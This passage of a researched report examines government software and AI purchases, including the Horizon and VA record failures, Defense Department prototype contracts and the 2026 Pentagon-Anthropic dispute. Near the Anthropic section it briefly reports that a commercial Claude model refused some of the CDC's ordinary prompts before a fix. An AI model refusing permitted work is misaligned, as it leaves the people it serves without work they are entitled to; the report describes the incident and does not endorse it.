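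The model does not explain the Post Office's behavior over the next decade. Once the Post Office had taken people to court, admitting that Horizon made errors would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction, so the longer it waited, the more damaging an admission would have been.

### The queue that nobody watched

In May 2018 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) awarded the software company Cerner a ten-year, $16 billion contract for a new electronic health record, according to Audacy's *Problems continue to plague VA electronic health record rollout, IG says*. A medical center in Spokane, Washington, was the first to use it, on October 24, 2020. One of its basic functions was to send doctors' orders for X-rays or follow-up appointments to the offices that would arrange them.

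The VA inspector general's report *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) explains how this went wrong. A doctor placing an order had to choose from a list of locations, some of which could not receive that type of order. If the doctor chose one of these, the software accepted the order as usual but sent it to an "unknown queue" that hospital staff could not see. The department's old system would have shown a warning and not let the doctor sign the order.

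Testing before the launch evidently missed the problem, which came to light when patients asked about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled. A technician reported the missing orders four days after the launch, and by the next day Cerner's service desk had found over 2,000 of them.

By June 2021 the software had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders. VA clinicians assessed 1,286 cases and found that the delays had harmed patients in 149 of them. They classed two as major harm, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up appointment for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. The order went into the queue, and the patient, who had a razor and a plan to use it, later called a crisis line.

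Cerner knew about the queue before the launch. One of its leaders told investigators that every customer had it, and customers had been discussing problems with it on the company's help forum since 2014. VA OIG found no evidence that Cerner gave the department "actionable information" about it beforehand.

After seeing a draft of this finding, Cerner produced a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor both said they had not known about the queue before the launch. The document referred to an email recording the approval, but VA's program office couldn't produce that email when investigators asked.

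The omission may not have been deliberate concealment. Cerner and the VA program office both maintained that the queue was a normal function, meant to catch orders the software could not deliver, so Cerner may have seen no fault to report. Hospitals that knew about the queue could check it every day, but the omission was serious because VA staff didn't know they had to. A specification test could easily have missed the problem, since the software was working as designed.

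VA's leaders then defended the system. The deputy secretary accepted the inspector general's two recommendations but said that the draft report contained "material errors or omissions" and that human error was the main reason for unfilled orders. In June 2022 the program's director told investigators that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the investigators had found 522 when they checked that morning.

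VA OIG (2024) told Congress that the department's leaders knew in 2021 that users were struggling with the system, but chose to install it at four more medical centers. When the system reached Columbus, Ohio, in April 2022, it still had safety problems that VA staff had already identified.

### Phoenix

In 2009, Canada's federal government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies, because it wanted to process pay more cheaply and efficiently. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes what happened with the replacement, called Phoenix.

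In 2012 IBM, the vendor, told officials that Phoenix, the system they wanted, would cost C$274 million to build and install, but their budget was C$155 million. The executives in charge removed or postponed some functions and shortened the schedule rather than ask for more money. They later canceled a pilot that would have tried Phoenix in one department first. The government began using Phoenix in early 2016.

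The Phoenix pay system lacked some essential functions at launch, such as processing requests for retroactive pay. The department responsible "knew about many of these critical weaknesses" beforehand, according to the auditor's findings quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *An ‘incomprehensible failure’*. Staff at the government's pay center and other departments had given warnings, but the executives either did not heed or did not fully understand them, according to the National Association of Federal Retirees' *Auditor General Report on Phoenix Pay System an “incomprehensible failure”* (2018).

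Phoenix cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars and caused financial trouble for tens of thousands of employees. The auditor general, Michael Ferguson, said the executives had put schedule and budget ahead of functionality and security, according to IT Business' *Auditor general calls Phoenix pay system rollout an ‘incomprehensible failure’*. He considered the decision to launch unreasonable even on the information available at the time.

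This is almost the reverse of Horizon. The buyer's managers knew about the problems and launched anyway, so a more candid vendor would probably have made little difference. IBM's warning about the cost was useful, but it doesn't prove that the company would have been as open about a fault, because a vendor gains from telling a customer that the work needs more money.

### Fraud accusations in Michigan

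Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further and let its software decide fraud cases. From October 2013, a system called MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. It sent a questionnaire to each claimant it suspected, often through an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could determine that the claimant had committed fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded repayment and added a penalty of up to four times the amount, which it could collect from wages and tax refunds.

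The agency later reviewed the fraud findings made up to August 2015. Of the findings the software made alone, 85 percent of 40,195 were wrong. An earlier review of a smaller group had put this error rate at 93 percent. Of the findings that involved an employee, 44 percent of 22,589 were wrong. Altogether, the agency made about 44,000 false accusations in less than two years.

These percentages are shares of the accusations, not of all unemployment claims, and they don't measure how much real fraud the system missed. Still, rechecking just 20 of the automatic findings at random would have exposed the problem, because staff could have expected about 17 to be wrong.

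Human involvement helped, but an employee reviewing a bad accusation may have little to go on besides the accusation and an unanswered questionnaire. The agency could see how its process treated people who didn't reply, so its main failure was not checking the results before acting on them. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people the agency had accused to seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, or about $450 for each false accusation, although not everyone accused was part of the case.

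### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sold scanners to hundreds of American schools. It said the scanners used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. Students could therefore walk through without emptying their bags.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of making false or unsupported claims about what its scanners could detect and how often they raised false alarms. According to the FTC's complaint, a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing there in October 2022. School officials afterward raised the scanner's sensitivity, and its false alarm rate reached 50 percent.

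Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court has decided whether it misled its customers. The settlement bars the company from making unsupported claims and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv maintained that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology.

Unlike larger agencies, a school can't easily run its own trials of a weapon scanner with hidden knives. On an ordinary day, people notice the false alarms but not the weapons that get through, so the scanner seems annoying but safe.

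New York City tried the scanners before buying any for its subway. In a pilot at 20 stations in the summer of 2024, police made 2,749 scans, which produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. Only about 4 percent of scans produced a false alarm, but about nine in ten alarms were false. The pilot could not measure how many weapons the scanners missed, since police did not search everyone who passed without an alarm.

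Evolv's chief executive had told investors that March that subways were not a good place to use the scanners. The company's sales material did not mention these doubts. The city went ahead with the pilot anyway, though it could stop after a month.

### A purchase stopped in time

VA kept expanding its troubled health record system, but it also made one of the better decisions in these cases when it dropped the SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine. The tool was meant to find signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers and alert crisis responders. VA had considered existing government-wide contracts before awarding a new one to a single vendor, so it could not compare rival versions of the tool as they developed.

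It could, however, compare the new tool with the ones it already used, and after doing so officials retired the new tool in January 2023. They asked whether it improved on the old ones enough to justify its cost, which is easier to answer than whether it was reliable enough in absolute terms. GAO does not report any hidden fault or publish an error rate, so the case does not show a buyer discovering a defect that a vendor had concealed.

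Stopping was also easy, because no hospital depended on the tool and the older tools were still running. By contrast, a hospital in Spokane would have had to move its patients' records and retrain its staff to abandon its new health record.

VA officials told GAO that they had not recorded any lessons from the decision, although the department was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention. A written comparison could have given those projects a benchmark to exceed. Federal guidance now directs agencies to share such knowledge, but as of September 2025 VA's policies still did not require anyone to write it down.

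### Silence, denial and commitment

| Purchase | Who knew of the problem before full use | The buyer's commitment by then | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Some of the vendor's staff, while the buyer had complaints from the trial | A contract signed in 1996 and revised in 1999 | The vendor's silence, then the buyer's denial |
| Veterans' health record | The vendor, though it saw the queue as a normal function | A ten-year contract | The vendor's silence, then the buyer's denial |
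| Phoenix | The buyer's managers | A fixed budget and a launch the managers would not delay | The buyer ignored warnings |
| MiDAS | Unclear | A system already making decisions | The buyer did not check results |
| Evolv in schools | The vendor, if the FTC is right | Signed contracts | Unsupported claims, as alleged |
| Evolv in the subway | The vendor had told investors of its doubts | A one-month pilot | None, since the pilot came first |
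| Suicide-risk tool | The buyer, from its own comparison | A development contract only | No record of lessons |

In every failed purchase, the agency committed before anyone had demonstrated that the system was reliable. This is weak evidence that committing early caused the failures, because these cases are as biased a sample as the military ones. The order of events within each case is more informative.

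Horizon fits the disclosure model, but the veterans' health record is harder to explain. Cerner already had its contract and had little to lose by warning hospitals to check a queue, so under the model it should have warned them. Most likely, nobody at the company thought the customer needed to know about the queue. A firm commitment doesn't help a vendor recognize a fault, though it may remove the fear of reporting one.

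Commitment had a clearer effect on the buyers. The Post Office and VA both defended their systems after users correctly reported problems, and Phoenix's managers went ahead despite warnings from the people who would have to run it. All three had promised a national system and were already installing it or about to. The two buyers that stopped, or could have stopped, with little difficulty were New York and the VA office behind the suicide-risk tool. Neither yet depended on what it was testing.

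## How do prototype contracts turn into full purchases?

In the civilian cases, the buyers that could stop easily were still testing a system. A prototype contract should give a government the same freedom with larger projects. The government pays a company to build an early version, sees how well it works and then decides whether to buy more. The US Defense Department spends over $16 billion a year on such projects through "other transaction agreements," which lie outside the standard federal contracting rules. But the law behind these agreements also lets the department place a much larger order with the same company without a new competition, and the department itself judges whether the prototype succeeded.

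### What section 4022 allows

The rules for prototype contracts are in section 4022 of title 10 of the United States Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. It defines a prototype broadly, including a proof of concept, a pilot, or a "novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes." A chatbot that a company already sells to the public can therefore qualify.

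A project has to meet only one of four conditions:

- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
- Every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

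The first condition, significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, is easy to meet. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), about 94 percent of the money in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 went to agreements that cited it. A nontraditional contractor need not be new to federal work. GAO's list of the largest recipients classifies Microsoft as nontraditional, with $1.7 billion.

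Officials and the vendor start a prototype agreement with what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper." The standard rules on inspection and acceptance don't apply unless the parties write something similar into the agreement. Companies can avoid setting up a special accounting system for government work, a requirement that has kept some of them away. Losing bidders have less recourse, because GAO generally reviews only whether an agency had the authority to use such an agreement, not whether it chose the right company.

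Ethics rules for procurement still apply, and officials must use competition "to the maximum extent practicable." Agreements worth over $5 million normally let GAO examine the company's records, but a company is exempt if, in the past year, it has signed no other agreement allowing a government audit. This exemption probably covers many of the newcomers the law is meant to attract.

This freedom could lead to better tests as well as weaker ones. Officials can write a demanding trial with withheld test data into a prototype agreement, and can change the trial as they learn which failures matter.

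The department can give a vendor a follow-on production award without a new competition if it chose the vendor competitively for the prototype and the vendor "successfully completed the prototype project." Senior officials must approve large agreements, and the cost of all options counts toward an agreement's size.

| Agreement | Expected cost | Who must approve it | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
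| Prototype | Over $100 million, up to $500 million | Head of the contracting office, or the director of certain agencies | None required |
| Prototype | Over $500 million | Senior procurement executive, or the director of certain agencies | At least 30 days before |
| Follow-on production | Over $100 million | A service's acquisition executive or an official of similar rank | At the time of the award |

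Congress gets a month's notice before a $600 million prototype award but no notice before a $2 billion production award, although the production award is harder to reverse.

### Who decides that a prototype succeeded?

Section 4022 allows a production award when "the Department determines" that the vendor has "successfully completed" the prototype. It doesn't define "successfully completed," and it doesn't require a failure rate, a test in realistic conditions or a tester from outside the program.

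The prototype agreement can define what counts as success. For software that finds vehicles in satellite images, the agreement could require it to find 95 percent of the vehicles in 2,000 images that the vendor has never seen, with at most one false alarm per ten images. If the agreement only requires the vendor to "demonstrate an AI-enabled capability that supports image analysts," one good demonstration on images taken in clear weather could be enough.

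The law refers to "successfully" completing the prototype *project*, which is not quite the same as building a prototype that works. If the project consists of six exercises, a vendor has arguably completed it after the sixth, however the exercises went. The word "successfully" must add some requirement, but if the criteria are vague, officials decide what it is after they have seen the results, when some of them may already have promised a deployment date. Vague criteria can also hurt vendors, since officials who have lost interest in a good product can decide that it fell short.

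Leaving the criteria open at first can be reasonable, since buyers of a new kind of system often don't yet know which failures will matter. The parties could set the criteria after the first trials and before the last, when they know more about the system but not whether it will pass.

### How often prototypes lead to production

The Defense Department committed over $18 billion through other transaction agreements for prototypes and production in fiscal 2024, ten times as much as in 2016. GAO found that prototypes received $56.3 billion of the $62.9 billion committed over the latest four years, or about 90 percent.

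Prototypes may still often lead to large purchases, because the department can also buy the finished system under a standard contract. It doesn't reliably track how often it does so. Its annual report to Congress for fiscal 2023 listed 48 standard production contracts that followed prototypes under the follow-on authority, but GAO found that only seven were. Most of the others were prototype or production agreements that officials had misclassified.

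The share of prototypes that lead to production matters because a trial is worth paying for only if it sometimes prevents a bad purchase. If nearly every prototype led to production, either the department would be very good at choosing companies or its prototypes would be screening out very little. The actual share is unknown, and nobody can currently tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

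GAO also looked at 18 weapon programs that used prototype agreements. Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for more development and testing, and then for production. Officials said standard contracts gave them more insight into costs and reduced the risk of overpaying. Only two programs planned to use the follow-on authority, two planned to deliver everything through prototype agreements, and four had not settled on a path. The sample isn't representative, but it suggests that major weapon programs don't normally use the follow-on authority.

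One of the four undecided cases shows that a prototype can stop a purchase. The Army wanted a longer-range howitzer, but it ended the prototype effort in December 2022 because the new turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing.

The Department of Defense signed a prototype agreement in 2018 for a system to support background checks on federal employees, and planned to fully deploy it in 2019. Despite several delays, the department awarded a production agreement in 2021 and had committed $324 million by April 2025. The Government Accountability Office doesn't say what the prototype had demonstrated before the production award. The Army's IVAS goggles also moved from a prototype agreement to a production agreement.

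AI systems will likely move from prototype to production without competition more often than weapons do. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made other transaction agreements the default for programs in the Defense Department's software acquisition pathway. Space Force officials told GAO that a small, software-heavy project suited the follow-on production authority better than a hardware-based one, and that skipping competition would save significant time.

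### The Oracle decision

The best-known dispute over a follow-on award involved the US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. After an accident damaged servers in January 2017, the command wanted to transfer its old software to the cloud. GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018) describes how a $2.4 million trial then led to an agreement worth up to $950 million.

A Defense Department office for working with technology companies published a short call for ideas and received 21 replies. In May 2017 the Army, which handled the contracting, signed a six-month prototype agreement with REAN Cloud to move six applications. In August it added the larger task of moving "enclaves" rather than individual applications, which raised the price to $9 million. In November the Transportation Command concluded that REAN had "performed the requirements," although the added work was still under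 way. The Army signed the production agreement on February 1, 2018, and other parts of the department could order through it.

The public notice mistakenly listed the value as $950,000. Oracle, a much larger software company that had not entered the original competition, protested less than three weeks after the agreement. By early March, senior officials had cut the ceiling to $65 million and restricted the agreement to the Transportation Command.

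In May GAO ruled against the Army on two grounds. The prototype agreement did not provide for a production award, and REAN had not completed the prototype, which included the work added in August. The Army had argued that it was buying only what REAN had already finished. GAO replied that the Army couldn't count the added work as part of the prototype when extending the agreement and then exclude it when deciding whether the prototype was complete. GAO recommended that the Army terminate the production agreement.

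The ruling gave buyers limited protection from unreliable systems. GAO didn't have to decide what "successfully" means, because nobody disputed that the added work was unfinished, and it didn't find that REAN's software worked badly. In *GAO Sustains Oracle's Other Transaction Authority (OTA) Protest* (2018), the law firm Arnold & Porter inferred that slightly different drafting and a slightly longer wait might have satisfied GAO.

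Congress has since made follow-on awards easier, though the vendor still has to complete the prototype. Since 2022 the department has been able to make one even if its original request for proposals did not mention the possibility, and in 2024 Congress allowed several separate awards from one prototype. The text GAO quoted in 2018 also predates the sentence that lets the department determine success.

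The case also shows how a small contract can give a vendor a large incentive not to report faults. In the earlier disclosure model, a vendor gained by reporting a fault only if the award was worth less than about $15.6 million to it. A $2.4 million prototype is well below that. But at a hypothetical profit margin of 10 percent, follow-on orders of $156 million would reach the threshold, and REAN's ceiling was six times as high. The ceiling only limited what could be ordered, and REAN's first order was for $14.1 million. Nothing in the decision suggests that REAN hid a fault, but a vendor in its position would have had a lot to lose by reporting one.

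### The Army's command network

A prototype can also lead to a large purchase by a different legal route. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control network, or NGC2, gathers data from sensors, vehicles and weapons so that commanders can see it in one place and sort it with AI tools. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by the defense technology company Anduril $99.6 million for 11 months of work, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025).

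A battalion and its headquarters had tried an experimental version of NGC2 in March, and the 4th Infantry Division already had firm plans to use the prototype as its main command system in a major exercise the next summer. One general called NGC2 "a blueprint for how we'll deliver future Army systems."

Seven weeks after the announcement, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote an internal memo advising the Army to treat it as "very high risk." BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* carries a Reuters account of Chiulli's findings. Any authorized user could open all the applications and data, regardless of security clearance, and the system kept no record of what they did. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. The Army had also not assessed the security of some third-party applications.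 One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had over 200 weaknesses that still needed to be assessed.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir, one of Anduril's partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Chiulli's supervisor, the Army's chief information officer, said the memo had helped the Army rank and reduce the security problems.

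These replies may all be true, but Palantir's is narrower than it first appears, because most of the weaknesses Chiulli listed concerned access rules and other companies' applications. Anduril also published an account of a live-fire exercise in which artillery crews using the new software fired 26 missions much faster than crews using the old system. A faster network can still be easier for an enemy to enter than the one it replaces.

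Meanwhile, Lockheed Martin led a team building another version with the 25th Infantry Division. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the network's common data layer, through which the other parts share information. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* reports that the Army gave no price and placed the order under a ten-year agreement for Anduril's products, capped at $20 billion. The order apparently wasn't a follow-on production award. If it wasn't, section 4022 didn't require anyone to determine that Anduril had successfully completed the prototype.

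This history can support two opposite conclusions. The first is that the prototype served its purpose. An Army official found and documented serious faults within weeks, before any soldier relied on the network in combat. The Army then tested Anduril's version in a series of exercises over several months, while a second team worked in parallel, before making its choice.

A second explanation is that the Army was too committed to the purchase for a bad result to stop it. The Army had announced how it would use the prototype before Chiulli wrote his memo. The public evidence that the faults are gone comes from the company and from the office managing the risk. The Army chose Anduril a month before a July exercise that Breaking Defense calls "the last test," and it already planned to equip all 11 of its divisions within five years. In May the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told senators that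 the biggest risk to the Army's modernization was going too slowly. He wanted to finish in two or three years, "because we know what we need to do."

The first reading is more convincing on security, where an official is on record as finding faults early. On reliability, there is little public evidence for either reading. A security review doesn't measure how often the network puts a friendly unit in the wrong place on the map or loses its data when an enemy jams the signal. The July exercise could have revealed such errors. But DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that Lockheed had by then agreed to help install its rival's data layer. A bad result would therefore have been more awkward to act on than in May.

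### Four agreements with AI companies

By July 2025 the Defense Department had prototype agreements with four leading AI developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic's had a two-year term and covered work to introduce AI across the department. Outsiders have had trouble learning what the companies agreed to do. The Intercept sued for records of the relationship, as Biddle (2026) explains in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

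Signing with four companies was a sensible way to avoid lock-in, because the department could compare their models and replace any one of them. The drawback, in the disclosure model, is that a buyer with three alternatives is more likely to leave when a vendor admits to a weakness. Within eight months the department had broken with Anthropic, though over a contract term rather than a fault found in use.

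### What Anthropic refused

The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and sworn statements from both sides. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude model since 2024. Anthropic's terms for defense work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare," and the Defense Department had granted the company a top-secret clearance while those limits were in place.

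In autumn 2025, while discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then made similar language a general requirement. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

Anthropic defended its proposed limits on both reliability and moral grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company's training and testing showed Claude wasn't safe for these uses, and that the limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes." In a public statement on February 26, he wrote that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do." He also argued that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases, and the company said that dropping the limits would contradict its own values.

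Anthropic's warning about Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons deserves some weight because vendors rarely gain by telling customers what their products can't do. But Anthropic also had a public reputation for caution to protect, and the court's account includes no failure rate for that use, so the department had no measurement to support the warning.

Hegseth had met Amodei two days before that statement. According to an undisputed account by an Anthropic executive, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had "never raised" them. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply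 chain risk and began a 180-day removal of its products.

### The department's case and the rulings

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, gave its reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit.

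If that is accurate, it is a serious practical objection, since an officer under attack can't wait for a vendor to answer the phone. Thayer (2026) argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor of essential AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. This uncertainty can matter even if the vendor never enforces its terms.

On August 27, 2026, the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and that the limits existed only in writing. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about contract language, writing "I think we are very close here." The court added that the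 department was free to choose another vendor.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, ruled the opposite way, two to one. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief that this case concerned a second designation under a different statute, so neither ruling directly cancels the other. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use posed a national-security risk covered by the law.

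Neither ruling is likely to be final. The government was expected to appeal the August decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

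Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, about a month after the 180 days ran out. The department needed more than half a year to leave, even though it had three other suppliers and strongly wanted to go.

### What the dispute teaches vendors about stating limits

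The department objected more to Anthropic's prohibition than to information about Claude's weaknesses, so vendors need not conclude that admitting a weakness is dangerous. Michael's memo says the risk grew when Anthropic "insisted on terms of service" stricter than the law. Anthropic could have supplied test results, advised against using Claude in autonomous weapons and left the decision to the department. That would have addressed the concern about reliability, but not the moral one. A vendor that states a limit might do better to separate its reliability concerns from its moral ones and to say which test result would lead it to lift the limit.

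Such a warning helps only if the buyer acts on it. *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that "any lawful use" terms shift responsibility for managing risk to the government. The government would then need to know at least as much about a model's failures as the company that trained it. It has some means of finding out. The department and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic doesn't supervise those tests. The tests could in principle have measured how Claude performs in the use that Anthropic called unreliable.

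Other details in the record are more likely to discourage vendors from reporting faults. In his memo, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. The record doesn't show whether they were asking about legality, morals or Claude's ability to do the task, and Amodei had already told the department that the company didn't object to the use. If they were asking about Claude's ability, a buyer should want vendors to raise such questions.

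In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. Government lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly in court. Companies that read those briefs may become more careful about what they put in writing, even about faults they have fixed.

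Hegseth compared Anthropic with other vendors and counted their silence in their favor. Those vendors may have disagreed with Anthropic, never tested their models for such uses, or raised their doubts privately. The skeptical buyer that Grossman and Milgrom describe would have asked which it was. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, and had reportedly negotiated a "safety layer." Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal message, but that is a competitor's opinion. If the report of a safety layer is right, the department would accept some safeguards from a vendor as long as they weren't bans.

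The punishment went well beyond a lost sale, and in the disclosure model, such added losses make reporting a fault less worthwhile. In the original example, reporting was worth $65 million to the vendor, given a 30 percent chance that the buyer would leave. If a buyer who leaves after such a report also costs the vendor $50 million in other business, the value of reporting falls by $15 million, to $50 million. Reporting would then pay only if the buyer had more than about a 64 percent chance of finding a hidden fault, up from 42 percent.

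The trade association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could make them a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that a government can simply not buy a model it finds unsuitable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Under that milder response, a vendor that was frank would still risk losing the sale, but would not risk losing its other customers.

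## Which payments and contract terms make it worthwhile to report faults?

A vendor that reports a fault can be fairly sure it will have to pay for the repair. If it keeps quiet, it loses money only when somebody else finds the fault. The buyer can change both costs through the contract, by setting conditions for each payment and specifying how it will respond to news of a fault.

### Four ways to pay

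Suppose again that a company's engineers notice that its storm-damage software misses wrecked mobile homes. What the company gains by telling the agency depends partly on how the agency pays.

| The agency pays for | What the vendor gains by reporting the fault | How a vendor can game the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Costs incurred | Payment for the repair, unless the agency cancels | Bill more hours than the job needs |
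| A date | Nothing from that payment | Deliver on time with the fault still there |
| A milestone | Time to repair the fault before the test, if someone else runs the test | Negotiate an easy test, or tune the software to known cases |
| Measured performance in use | The agency's help with a fault that lowers its score | Negotiate a low target or a long list of excuses |

When an agency reimburses a vendor's costs, the vendor has much less to fear from reporting a fault, because the agency pays for the repair. But the vendor also has much less reason to prevent faults.

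Agencies commonly pay for AI by date. Most of the purchases that GAO examined closely included licenses, usually for software that the vendor runs as a service, and a license fee normally comes due when a new period begins. The General Services Administration wants to pay for its chatbot platform by usage instead, because it expects most employees to make little use of the platform. A vendor paid by usage earns less if people give up on a bad tool, but people keep using a tool when they don't notice its errors.

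A milestone payment depends on a result, but the contract may specify the wrong one. The Post Office's first large payment for Horizon depended on how many offices had the system, regardless of whether their accounts were accurate. This was only a little better than the Army's options on the Sergeant York, which came due on set dates rather than on a result.

### Paying for bad news

In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) ask how to pay someone who learns early that a project will probably fail. They mainly consider managers inside a company, but a vendor is in a similar position. The best contract they find pays the most for success, less for failure after an early warning, and the least for failure without a warning.

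Whether a warning costs the buyer anything depends on how the buyer responds. If the agency hears about the mobile homes and sends inspectors to check them by hand, it can still see later how well the software did and pay for that, as it would have without the warning. If it cancels the project instead, it will never know whether the vendor did careful work and had bad luck, so paying for bad news also rewards vendors that didn't try very hard.

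Levitt and Snyder therefore find that the buyer gains by promising to continue some projects it expects to lose money on. A buyer that can't credibly make this promise may do better not to seek warnings. Their model assumes that everyone can eventually see whether the project succeeded, so an agency that never measures the system's error rate can't use this kind of contract.

### The F-35's on-time bonus

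Lockheed Martin's contract for three batches of F-35 fighters offered a bonus for on-time delivery, but the company could still earn part of it on aircraft delivered up to 60 days late, with the amount shrinking each day. GAO reported in 2025 that the company had earned a large share of this bonus for two of the batches despite delivering aircraft late. In 2024, it delivered all 110 of its aircraft late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before.

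A sliding bonus can be reasonable. If the company had lost the whole bonus on the first late day, it would have had a strong reason to hand over unfinished aircraft on the deadline, and after that day it would have had no bonus left to earn by hurrying.

The program's next decision is harder to defend. Officials learned that Lockheed would earn almost none of the on-time bonus for a later batch because new hardware and software were delayed, so they changed the contract and redirected the unearned money. Over $100 million went to software laboratories, and over $100 million more went to repairs, hardware and test equipment. This spending addressed real causes of delay, but the change also showed the company that it might recover a lost bonus in another form, an example of what economists call a soft budget constraint.

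The engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, faced penalties for lateness but still earned between 37 and 78 percent of the available fees on three batches. Its bonuses for fast engine assembly exceeded its penalties of over $10 million. When a contract sets several targets, a vendor can miss the one that matters most to the buyer and still earn more in bonuses than it loses in penalties.

According to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD’s Largest Weapons Program* (2025), the Defense Department agreed with four of GAO's six recommendations and said it would keep evaluating whether Lockheed could deliver on schedule.

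The program also made a more promising arrangement in July 2024, when it began accepting aircraft that could not yet fight but withheld about $5 million for each. It releases part of the money when Lockheed meets certain criteria, such as showing that the weapons work, so the company can't collect it by delivering another aircraft with the same fault. By May 2025 the program had accepted 174 of these aircraft, so the full sum would come to about $870 million.

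### When performance in use becomes negotiable

When the government pays for performance in use, the vendor earns more only if the system works. Such terms still leave a lot of room for negotiation, as the F-35 maintenance contracts examined in GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) show.

From 2020 to 2023, Lockheed could earn a bonus based on how often the aircraft were able to perform all their missions. Every quarter, the company and the program office adjusted the measured rate for problems outside the company's control, such as maintenance that the military had postponed. In 19 of 39 performance periods, the adjustment moved the company into a higher bonus bracket. Lockheed received over $55 million in bonuses, but would have earned about $30 million at the unadjusted rates.

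GAO found the reasons for the adjustments valid under the contract, and a vendor shouldn't lose money because its customer damaged a part. But the adjustments gave Lockheed a reason to document its customer's failings carefully and no similar reason to document its own.

The targets were also lower than the military's own requirements. Officials told GAO that the company had a lot of leverage in negotiations and that the requirements exceeded what contractors considered possible. For 2024, they dropped the readiness bonus and paid for the supply of parts instead. They set the supply target at 77 percent, down from 82 percent in 2023, when the actual figure for the last quarter was 76 percent.

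The share of time that F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal 2021 to 25 percent in fiscal 2025. The program office accepted all three of GAO's recommendations, and Lockheed said it had advanced more than $2 billion for spare parts, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

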